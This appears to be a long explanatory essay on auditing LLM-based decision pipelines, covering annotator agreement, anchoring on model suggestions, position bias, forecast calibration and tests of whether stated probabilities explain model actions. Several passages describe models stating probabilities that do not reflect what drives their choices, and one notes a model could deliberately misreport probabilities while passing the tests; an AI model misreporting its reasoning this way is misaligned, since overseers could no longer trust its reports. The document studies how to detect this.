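The agreement rate also depends on which pairs the annotators see. With two crops and 64 seasons, there are 128 outcomes and 8,128 possible pairs. Nearly half of these pairs compare a crop with itself in another season, such as apples in a drought with apples in a mild year. These comparisons help to fix the utilities, but they don't show which crop is better. If the annotators saw a random sample of all the pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on every same-crop pair, an overall rate of 70.4% would mean they agreed on only 41% of the pairs that compare different crops. This is an extreme case, since real agreement on same-crop pairs is surely below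 100%, but Liu and colleagues can't rule it out with the single rate they report for each model.

Only 64 of the 8,128 pairs compare the two crops in the same season. A farmer would find these comparisons the most natural ("if next year is like this, which would I rather have planted?"), and they bear most directly on the decision. A study that reported agreement on these pairs separately would be more useful for an audit, even if it were much smaller.

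### Can a model replace an annotator?

Researchers who want to use a model in place of human annotators have to decide how much agreement is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the others. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

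Suppose growers A, B and C each mark 100 pairs. A researcher leaves out A and counts, for each pair, how many of B and C agree with the model and how many agree with A. Say the model does at least as well as A on 80 pairs, and A does at least as well as the model on 85. These add up to more than 100 because ties count for both. A leads by 5 pairs in 100, or 0.05. Calderon and colleagues allow the model to be somewhat worse because human work costs more, with a tolerance of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a tolerance of 0.2, a significance test shows that the model is good enough to replace A. With 0.1, the same data are inconclusive. The researcher repeats this for B and C, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

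In their experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten data sets. The exception was MT-Bench, where people compare two chatbot conversations. It is the closest of the ten to DeLLMa's task. GPT-4o matched the majority of annotators on 68% of items, while pairs of annotators agreed on 66%. Matching a majority is easier than matching an individual, whose answers are noisier, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o was as good as a person. It did not pass against any annotator, even with the tolerance of 0.2. But each annotator had marked only about 82 items, and a small sample makes it hard to pass, so this result is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems.

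Omar and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require the same people to mark every item. They take three human answers per item, replace one with the model's, and compute alpha, a measure of agreement, before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with an allowance for sampling error. They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Of the model and data set pairs, 35.3% passed, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. On MultiPref, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell to 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On a data set about persuasion, it fell from 0.31 to 0.18 or lower with every model.

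DeLLMa's published rates allow a rough version of this test. If a third annotator also agreed with the other two on 77.5% of pairs, the average disagreement among the three would be 22.5%. Replacing one of them with GPT-4, which disagrees with people on 29.6% of pairs, would raise the average to (22.5 + 29.6 + 29.6) / 3 = 27.2%. That increase of about a fifth is twice what the test permits. To pass, GPT-4 would have needed to agree with people on about 74% of pairs. So the rates are not on par even by a standard that accepts a slightly worse judge to reduce cost, unless the gap comes from a small sample or from the "uncertain" labels.

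Passing the test doesn't prove much when people hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass once alpha, the measure of agreement between people, fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. The test's tolerance for worse judgment also suits labelling data cheaply, but a farmer about to commit a year's income to one crop has little reason to accept worse judgment to save money on annotators.

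### Agreement after people have seen the answer

Outside a study, people usually read the model's judgment before giving their own. They may then anchor on it, starting from the suggestion and not moving far enough away. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. Without suggestions, these majority decisions included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

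The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score against the human labels was 0.47 when people worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its answers. Annotators did not work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. Liu and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 in DeLLMa.

Part of the increase could be legitimate, since with 20 possible labels a suggestion might remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. There is no independent answer key to check the labels against. But the suggestions clearly changed the results. People working alone found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's labels found 19.

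Expertise may not protect annotators from being influenced by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Two older experiments found less influence. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), suggestions raised agreement among experts by only about 0.1, and the assisted experts agreed with unassisted colleagues as much as those colleagues agreed with each other. Students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many wrong suggestions. Both studies predate GPT-4, whose more plausible suggestions may be harder to reject.

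Modest anchoring on GPT-4's answers would have reversed DeLLMa's comparison. If the annotators had adopted GPT-4's answer on one pair in three and judged the rest themselves, their agreement with it would have risen from 70.4% to 80.3%, which is higher than their agreement with each other. A company that reports how often its users accept a pipeline's rankings is measuring something like the 80.3%, because those users have already seen the model's answer. To get a figure comparable to Liu and colleagues' 70.4%, it would have to collect some users' answers before showing them the ranking.

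### Models that disagree with themselves

A model's preference can also depend on which option it reads first. Researchers test for this by asking the same question again with the options swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight models failed to adjust their verdicts correctly after an average of 31.4% of swaps, and the best model after 24.4%. For long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one data set, and the older GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another.

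These contradictions limit how often a model can agree with a person who has settled preferences. If the model picks whichever text comes first, it will match that person in one order and not in the other. So a model that contradicts itself on a share *f* of pairs can agree with the person on at most 1 − *f*/2 of them, averaged over both orders. For GPT-5.2 on those long texts, the limit is 72%.

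The direction of the effect varies by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the comparisons of text summaries in which swapping their order changed the model's preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, and it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 cases and leaned much less toward the second position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models and found that frontier and reasoning models leaned less toward one position than small, cheap ones did. On MT-Bench, their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. People's agreement in Calderon and colleagues' MT-Bench sample was 0.49 on a version of kappa for several annotators. The best models may therefore be close to human level there, though the two studies may not have used the same items.

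A low overall leaning doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs, each in both orders. If it picks the first option both times on 15 pairs and the second option both times on another 15, its leaning is zero, yet it contradicts itself on 30 pairs. *Reliability without Validity* reports an excellent leaning of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an auditor would also want to know how often the model contradicts itself.

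DeLLMa's shuffling prevents an order effect from systematically favouring one crop, but the effect still adds noise, and a user can't see which judgments it changed. A developer could have the model rank each batch twice in different orders and mark the outcomes whose rank changed. This would double the number of ranking calls but give the user a short list of judgments worth checking.

Models seem to have trouble mostly with close calls. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares models with teachers who had judged which of two texts was easier for students to read. The models changed their answers mainly when the texts were similar in difficulty, and two GPT models that changed their answers equally often differed in how well they ranked the texts overall. This is partly reassuring because a mistake between two nearly equal outcomes does little harm, but it is less reassuring if the outcomes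 look similar only to the model. For example, two of DeLLMa's outcomes could have similar descriptions but differ by thousands of dollars in practice.

Models can also have circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles when GPT-4-Turbo compared other models' answers, generally more often when the answers were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, produced more cycles. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters*, cycles are largely the same indecision that appears when the order of the options changes, and the two have a correlation of 0.93.

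*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation: the model may switch between several internally consistent orderings. For example, it might rank crops sometimes by price (apples, pears, grapes), sometimes by yield (pears, grapes, apples) and sometimes by resistance to drought (grapes, apples, pears). If it uses each ordering a third of the time, apples beat pears, pears beat grapes, and grapes beat apples, each in two thirds of comparisons. This cycle is a version of a paradox about majority voting. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which looks for such cycles when models set priorities, traces the study of majority preferences back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century.

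A user of DeLLMa would never see a cycle like this. Each ranking GPT-4 writes is a list, which can't be circular, and the Bradley-Terry step assigns one utility to each outcome. If the comparisons form a balanced cycle, all three crops get the same utility. The farmer would conclude that the model rates the crops equally, when its comparisons actually reflect three conflicting priorities. Those priorities would be worth showing to the farmer, who may well know whether drought or price should come first.

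### Whose preferences count?

Liu and colleagues score DeLLMa's final choices by price times yield in the following year, but they score its rankings by agreement with their own judgments. The two measures don't track each other closely. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 differ by less than a point in agreement with the annotators, but GPT-4 chose the right crop 12.5 points more often. This is thin evidence, from only three models and one year of harvests, but it is a reason not to treat agreement as a substitute for measured results.

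When the goal is profit, human preferences are only a proxy, and some of DeLLMa's comparisons can be settled without an annotator. For example, if costs stay the same, apples with a higher price and an unchanged yield earn more than apples with an unchanged price and a lower yield. A developer could pick out all such pairs automatically and count how often the model ranks them wrongly. This would test only the easy comparisons, but each wrong ranking would be a definite error, whereas a disagreement with an annotator may not be.

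Measured results can't settle how much goals such as keeping the farm in the family or avoiding a ruinous year should matter. That depends on the user's preferences, so agreement with other people may be misleading. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, even though it did not represent the smaller group. Similarly, a model could agree well with annotators who care about average profit but serve a heavily indebted grower badly. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when researchers know which group each annotator belongs to.

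The most direct check for one farmer is to have them mark some pairs before seeing the model's ranking. Fifty pairs would take perhaps half an hour. If the model matched 35 of them, the true agreement rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%. That range is too wide to certify the ranking, but the test would be enough to expose a model that is working toward a different goal. The farmer could also look at the 15 mismatches and decide in each case whether they or the model was wrong.

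## How far do people and models agree on forecasts, and are the forecasts right?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a drought will continue, while a hydrologist gives 0.6. If the drought continues, the model's forecast was closer, although a single drought is weak evidence about who forecasts better. If someone separately asks the model how likely the drought is to end and it answers 0.4, its two probabilities add up to 1.2, so they can't both be right, whether or not the drought continues.

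An auditor can compare a model's probability with a person's, with what happened, or with the model's other probabilities. These comparisons can give different results. For example, one forecaster might give two events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If both events happen, the two forecasters have equally good records even though they disagreed by 0.4 on each event.

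Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa's forecasts with actual events rather than with people's probabilities. This is the better test once the events have happened, because prices and harvests don't depend on an annotator's opinion.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

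Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 0.7, and 0.25 by reporting 0.9.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher groups forecasts with similar probabilities and finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, with more weight for larger groups. Here is an invented record of 20 forecasts:

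| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 0.245. A second forecaster who gave all 20 events a probability of 0.45 would have a calibration error of zero, because nine of them happened, but these forecasts would not help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Their Brier score would be 0.2475, slightly worse than the first forecaster's. Forecasts with a low calibration error are useful only if they also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

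### One season of crop forecasts

Liu and colleagues worked out by hand which value each of DeLLMa's factors took in the following season, such as whether the price of apples rose, and compared those values with the models' forecasts. The calibration error, which they describe as reasonable for all three models, was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3.

But a forecaster who knew nothing could have done better by giving every value in the full crop forecast a probability of one third. Their calibration error would be exactly zero, because one of the three values for each of the 16 factors comes true.

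Liu and colleagues also report the negative log-likelihood, which does reward knowledge. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the value that came true. Lower is better, and giving each of three values a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. If Liu and colleagues used natural logarithms and averaged over the factors, as is usual, then GPT-4 and Gemini did about as well as someone who assigned equal probabilities without reading the market report, and Claude did worse. The forecasts may well have been calibrated, but they don't seem to have been very informative about that season.

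One season is too little to judge any of these models, though. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave its favoured value for each of the 16 factors a probability of 0.45, about 7 of those values should come true, but 5 or 9 would be unremarkable. The measured gap would average about 0.10 through luck alone, which is more than the 0.08 difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3. The true uncertainty is larger because the factors are not independent. For example, if higher fuel costs push up the price of all fruit, seven price forecasts turn out right or wrong together.

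It takes about 36 independent forecasts to reliably distinguish events that happen 80% of the time from those that happen 60% of the time. A pipeline that makes one drought forecast a year would need about 36 years. Testing it on past seasons is faster, but the model may have read about them in training. That may have happened here, since the study tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the 2022 season. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only on questions published after its training data ended, and by restricting its web searches to earlier articles.

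### What "likely" means

DeLLMa's forecasts are first given in words, and its code converts each word to a number. A reader may take the same word to mean a different number, and the model may act as if the word meant yet another.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used bets to infer the probabilities that models attach to words such as "likely". They offered a model a choice between, for example, a 45% chance of winning $100 and a "likely" chance of winning $100, and varied the percentage until the model picked each option half the time. They also list typical human readings of the same words from earlier research by Belem and colleagues. The table shows some of these values beside those in BIRD's lookup table.

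| Label | BIRD's lookup table | People | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | 100% | 90% | 68% | 52% |
| Likely | 80% | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| Somewhat likely | 60% | 70% | 45% | 5% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 40% | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini probably doesn't interpret "somewhat likely" as 5%. A model that avoids vague odds would also reject the worded bet, and this method can't separate that avoidance from the meaning of the word. Wang and colleagues also told the models not to calculate expected values, which may have made the models' choices cruder. Still, a model that acts as if "likely" means 50% is a problem for any pipeline in which the model uses its own labels to make the final choice.

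Wang and colleagues found that most models put the probability words in roughly the same order. Some small models were exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, treated "likely" as 5% and "unlikely" as 20%.

The likelihood labels in DeLLMa's own forecast add up to well over 100% when converted using the human readings. The forecast labelled three possible climates "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "unlikely". Only one of the three can occur, but a typical reader takes the labels to mean 90%, 70% and 25%, which add up to 185%. The labels for each of the other five factors in the same printed forecast add up to between 175% and 180%. The prompt may partly explain this, because the sample answer it gives GPT-4 to follow uses the same three labels for drought, heavy rain and snowstorms.

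DeLLMa's code scales each set of numbers to add up to 1, which hides the excess. Even with the human readings as its lookup table, "very likely" would become 0.90 / 1.85 = 0.49, lower than the 0.56 that BIRD's numbers gave. As before, a farmer could accept the label and still get a recommendation to plant avocados when a 90% chance of drought would favour grapes. Asking the model for percentages that add up to 100 would remove this misunderstanding, though the percentages could still be wrong.

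### Models against crowds and experts

If a farmer and a model disagree about the drought, it matters which of them usually forecasts better. ForecastBench tests forecasting skill by regularly publishing new yes-or-no questions about future events. The questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from public data series. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the researchers who built ForecastBench asked members of the public and forecasting experts a total of 200 questions, 20 per person, and combined their answers.

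*Foresight Arena* (2026) repeats the resulting Brier scores. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.096, the public scored about 0.121, and the best models at the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.136. Calibrated forecasters who were equally sure of every answer would get these scores by being right about 89%, 86% and 84% of the time. The models improved to 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast for the market questions, but a model that starts from people's answers isn't an independent check on them.

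Those models date from 2024. Experts were apparently still ahead in early 2025, when the forecasting site Metaculus titled its tournament results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In 2026, Yuan and colleagues described the best forecasting systems as competitive with human experts. That is plausible given how much models have improved, but they didn't test it. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, and they reported no human scores on those questions. The score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was worse than the 2024 models, because Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

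A superforecaster is probably the wrong comparison for an audit. The reviewer is usually one person, and ForecastBench scores humans on their combined answers, which tend to be better than a typical member's. A model that trails the combined public could still beat most individuals. Professional knowledge may help less than one would hope, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that even subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own field.

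However, the same report notes that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus series includes questions about podcast rankings. Accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about Californian avocados. A grower may also know things that no search would find, such as that all the neighbours are pulling out their citrus trees.

### Disagreement with a better forecaster

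Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a reviewer answers 70% correctly. If their errors are independent, the two disagree on 38% of questions, and the model is right in 63% of those cases. If the reviewer overruled the model every time they disagreed, the accuracy of the final answers would fall from 80% to 70%.

Agreement is also weaker evidence that a forecast is right if the reviewer and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The table compares independent errors with a case in which both are wrong on 15% of questions. In each case, the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%.

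| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 62% | 80% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 10% | 19% |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is right | 63% | 75% |

When the reviewer and the model share errors, they agree much more often, but the reviewer is a worse safeguard. The model is wrong on 20% of questions whether errors are shared or independent. The reviewer disagrees with 70% of those wrong answers if errors are independent, but only 25% if they are shared.

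*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same problem for having a second model review the forecasts. Two models trained on similar text may both forecast that a high price will last because the market report sounds confident, and the second would then approve the first one's mistake. A second model still helps if its errors are different enough, but a developer has to measure this on questions with known answers because the agreement rate doesn't show it.

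A disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, so a reviewer's best response is usually to look at the evidence behind both forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* argues that good search is probably the most important part of good forecasting. If a hydrologist puts the chance of a drought at 0.6 and the model puts it at 0.8, the hydrologist could start by checking whether the model had this month's reservoir levels. If it didn't, the hydrologist has a specific reason to prefer 0.6. If it did, and it also had data that the hydrologist hasn't seen, perhaps the hydrologist should move toward 0.8.

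### Checks that need no outcome

A farmer who can't wait until the harvest to judge a forecast can use coherence checks to find some errors immediately. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy".

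Hess and Levine cite a theorem that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, under the Brier score or any other rule that rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a dry season and 0.5 to a season that isn't dry. Lowering both by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The total squared error then falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the season is dry, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it isn't.

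The theorem doesn't guarantee that the corrected forecast is accurate, and it can't be used to tell which of the two numbers was wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Setting both to 0.45 removes the contradiction. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction changes the first number, which was already correct.

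Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks and ran them on models from 2024. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. These are some of the failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI:

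| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Newer models still have this problem. The probabilities that Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster gave for an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the sums had a root-mean-square error of 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the error was 0.47. The forecaster answers each question separately, so nothing in the procedure makes the answers consistent.

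Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer violations generally had better Brier scores. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions from news articles. It was highest for the check on conditional probabilities (last row of the table), at 0.92 and 0.71. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of models, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

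These correlations help someone choose between models but don't show whether a particular forecast is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording, and so does one that confidently predicts rain throughout a drought. Making a model's forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to make them more consistent, but saw no reliable gain in accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 3%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts removed all the measured contradictions but made the score 4% worse.

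Yuan and colleagues got the best results by training a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score by 9%, but by only 3% when they left the reasoning out. The reasoning apparently helps show which of two conflicting forecasts to trust more, and a human reviewer could use it the same way.

In DeLLMa, these checks should be run on GPT-4's answers before the code processes them, because the code's scaling and multiplying make the finished forecast coherent whatever GPT-4 wrote. A useful test would be to ask GPT-4 separately for the probability that the avocado yield falls, that the price rises if the yield falls, and that both happen. If its answers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.45, they are consistent with each other but contradict the 0.25 that the code would get for both happening by treating price and yield as independent. These checks would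 not reveal a scenario that GPT-4 left out, such as a late frost, because the probabilities of the listed scenarios would still add up to 1.

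## Do the stated probabilities account for the decision?

Suppose a model reads a patient's file, puts the probability of heart disease at 0.3 and recommends no further tests. A cardiologist reads the same file, also arrives at 0.3 and sees no reason to object. But the model may have based its recommendation on something else, such as the patient's age, and might have recommended the same thing after writing 0.6. Agreeing with the probability wouldn't tell the cardiologist whether the recommendation depended on it.

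A model's stated probabilities are less likely to account for the decision when the model picks the action itself than when code calculates the choice from them, as in DeLLMa.

### Answering or declining

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, looked for this gap in a setting where arithmetic fixes the right choice. A model can answer a question or decline it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining scores 0. If the model's answer is right with probability *c*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average, so the model should answer only if

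*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The model needs a confidence of 0.5 when the penalty is 1, 0.91 when it is 10, and 0.99 when it is 100.

The ten models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its choices matched the choice implied by its stated confidence. The other models ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

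When code applied the rule to the stated confidences instead, all ten models scored better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the confidences are often useful and that the models don't use them. On these questions, though, all ten models still scored below zero at the high penalties, and a model that declined every question would have scored zero. The improvement could therefore come from declining more often rather than from knowing when to decline.

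Other experiments found models more responsive. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), capable models changed their emergency triage recommendations when researchers varied how bad they said a missed emergency or a needless escalation would be. Google DeepMind's *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that strengthening a confidence signal inside the models made them decline less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The confidence that the models stated separately also helped predict when they would decline. So confidence and choice are linked in some settings, though the signal that drives the choice may not be the stated confidence.

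Judging a model by penalties that a researcher has set is also a problem, because a model that always answers may be ignoring its confidence, or it may be acting on it but giving little weight to the penalty. A test that doesn't require knowing how the model weighs outcomes would help.

### The sufficiency test

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a model's stated probabilities account for its decisions. They ask the model about the same patient in two separate conversations. One prompt asks for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The other asks whether the model can make a diagnosis, and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. If the model says it can't make a diagnosis, that counts as deferring, so it has three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Because the conversations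 are separate, the model can't choose a probability to fit a diagnosis it has already given, or a diagnosis to fit a probability.

The sufficiency test asks whether the stated probability contains everything about the patient's condition that went into the action. Let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *a* be the action. The model passes if

P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*).

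In words, once someone knows the stated probability, learning the action should not help them guess who is ill. Here are 100 invented patients for whom a model stated a probability of 0.3:

| Model's action | Patients | Ill, if the model passes | Ill, if the model fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose heart disease | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Rule it out | 80 | 24 (30%) | 16 (20%) |

In both columns 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so the stated probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. But in the last column the model's actions separate the ill patients from the healthy ones, even though it states the same probability for all of them. A doctor who saw only that probability would miss information the model had used, perhaps a detail of the heart tracing.

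Yamin and colleagues measure the size of a failure by how much knowing the action improves a prediction of who is ill. Predicting 0.3 for every patient in the table gives an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who also knew the actions in the last column could predict 0.7 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, which lowers the error by 19%, to 0.17.

The test doesn't require the model to calculate expected utility perfectly. Yamin and colleagues allow for any decision maker who picks the action probabilities *q* that maximise

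Σ *q*ₐ × EUₐ(*p*) − C(*q*),

where EUₐ(*p*) is the expected utility of action *a* and C is a penalty term that makes choices partly random. One common choice of C gives the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model that DeLLMa uses, with expected utilities in place of utilities. For every decision maker of this kind, the patient's file affects the action only through *p*. Once *p* is fixed, only preferences and chance remain, and neither can tell an ill patient from a healthy one. So if the action still carries information about the illness, no decision maker in this large class could have held the stated probability and acted as the model did.

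However, a model can pass this test while its choices depend on something they shouldn't. Suppose men and women with a stated probability of 0.3 are equally likely to be ill, but the model diagnoses the men more often. The model passes because knowing its action doesn't help predict who is ill. To detect this dependence, an auditor has to compare the diagnoses of men and women directly.

### The monotonicity test

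A model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would also pass the sufficiency test, because random actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which requires the choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, the test looks at whether the share of patients diagnosed keeps moving the same way. The table shows this share for three invented models:

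| Stated probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| About 0.4 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| About 0.8 | 85% | 35% | 10% |

Model A passes the test, but Model B fails because it diagnoses more patients as its stated probability of illness rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then fewer at 0.8. Model C passes even though it mostly diagnoses the patients it rates as healthy, because the test assumes nothing about utilities and a decision maker who preferred wrong diagnoses would behave the same way. A hospital could safely add the assumption that diagnosing ill people is better than diagnosing healthy ones, and Model C would then fail.

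A sensible model might defer rarely at 0.1, often at 0.4 and rarely again at 0.8, so its rate of deferring need not move in one direction as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value *d*ₐ, which is its utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. The sum Σ *q*ₐ(*p*)*d*ₐ must not fall as *p* rises. They don't know the utilities, so they sort the stated probabilities into five groups and use a program to look for values of *d* that make the sum rise from each group to the next by as wide a margin as possible. The model strictly passes if the best margin is positive and weakly passes if it is zero, while a negative margin is a violation.

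Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from probabilities, actions and outcomes without assuming a utility function. If both hold, the data could have come from a near-rational decision maker who believed the stated probabilities. But they stress that passing the test is closer to failing to disprove the stated probabilities than to proving them, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its probabilities and still pass.

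A model wouldn't need much sophistication to misstate its probabilities and still pass both tests. It could halve every probability, stating 0.3 when it works from 0.6 and 0.2 when it works from 0.4. Each stated number would still correspond to exactly one underlying number, and their order would be unchanged. Comparing the stated probabilities with the patients' later diagnoses would reveal the halving as poor calibration, so someone still has to check them against outcomes.

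### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real data, and a pediatrician built statistical models to generate the fever and colic cases. Each task had 200 cases, and each language model answered every case five times.

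All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. For the test, Yamin and colleagues estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the outcome beyond what the stated probability reveals. They then used a random forest, a standard statistical prediction method, to predict the outcome with and without the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, with a negative figure meaning that the predictions got worse.

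| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

These results are more mixed than 16 failures out of 16, because the confidence interval lies above zero in only eight of the combinations, including all four for heart disease. The prediction test may also be the more reliable of the two. Five answers about one patient share a single outcome, which can make a coincidence look like a pattern. Yamin and colleagues guarded against this in the prediction test by keeping each patient's answers together in either the training data or the test data, but they don't describe a similar precaution for the mutual information.

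A model that gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis will have a figure near zero however poor its stated probabilities are, because its action can add little information. This may explain some of the zeros for diabetes, the task with the weakest monotonicity results.

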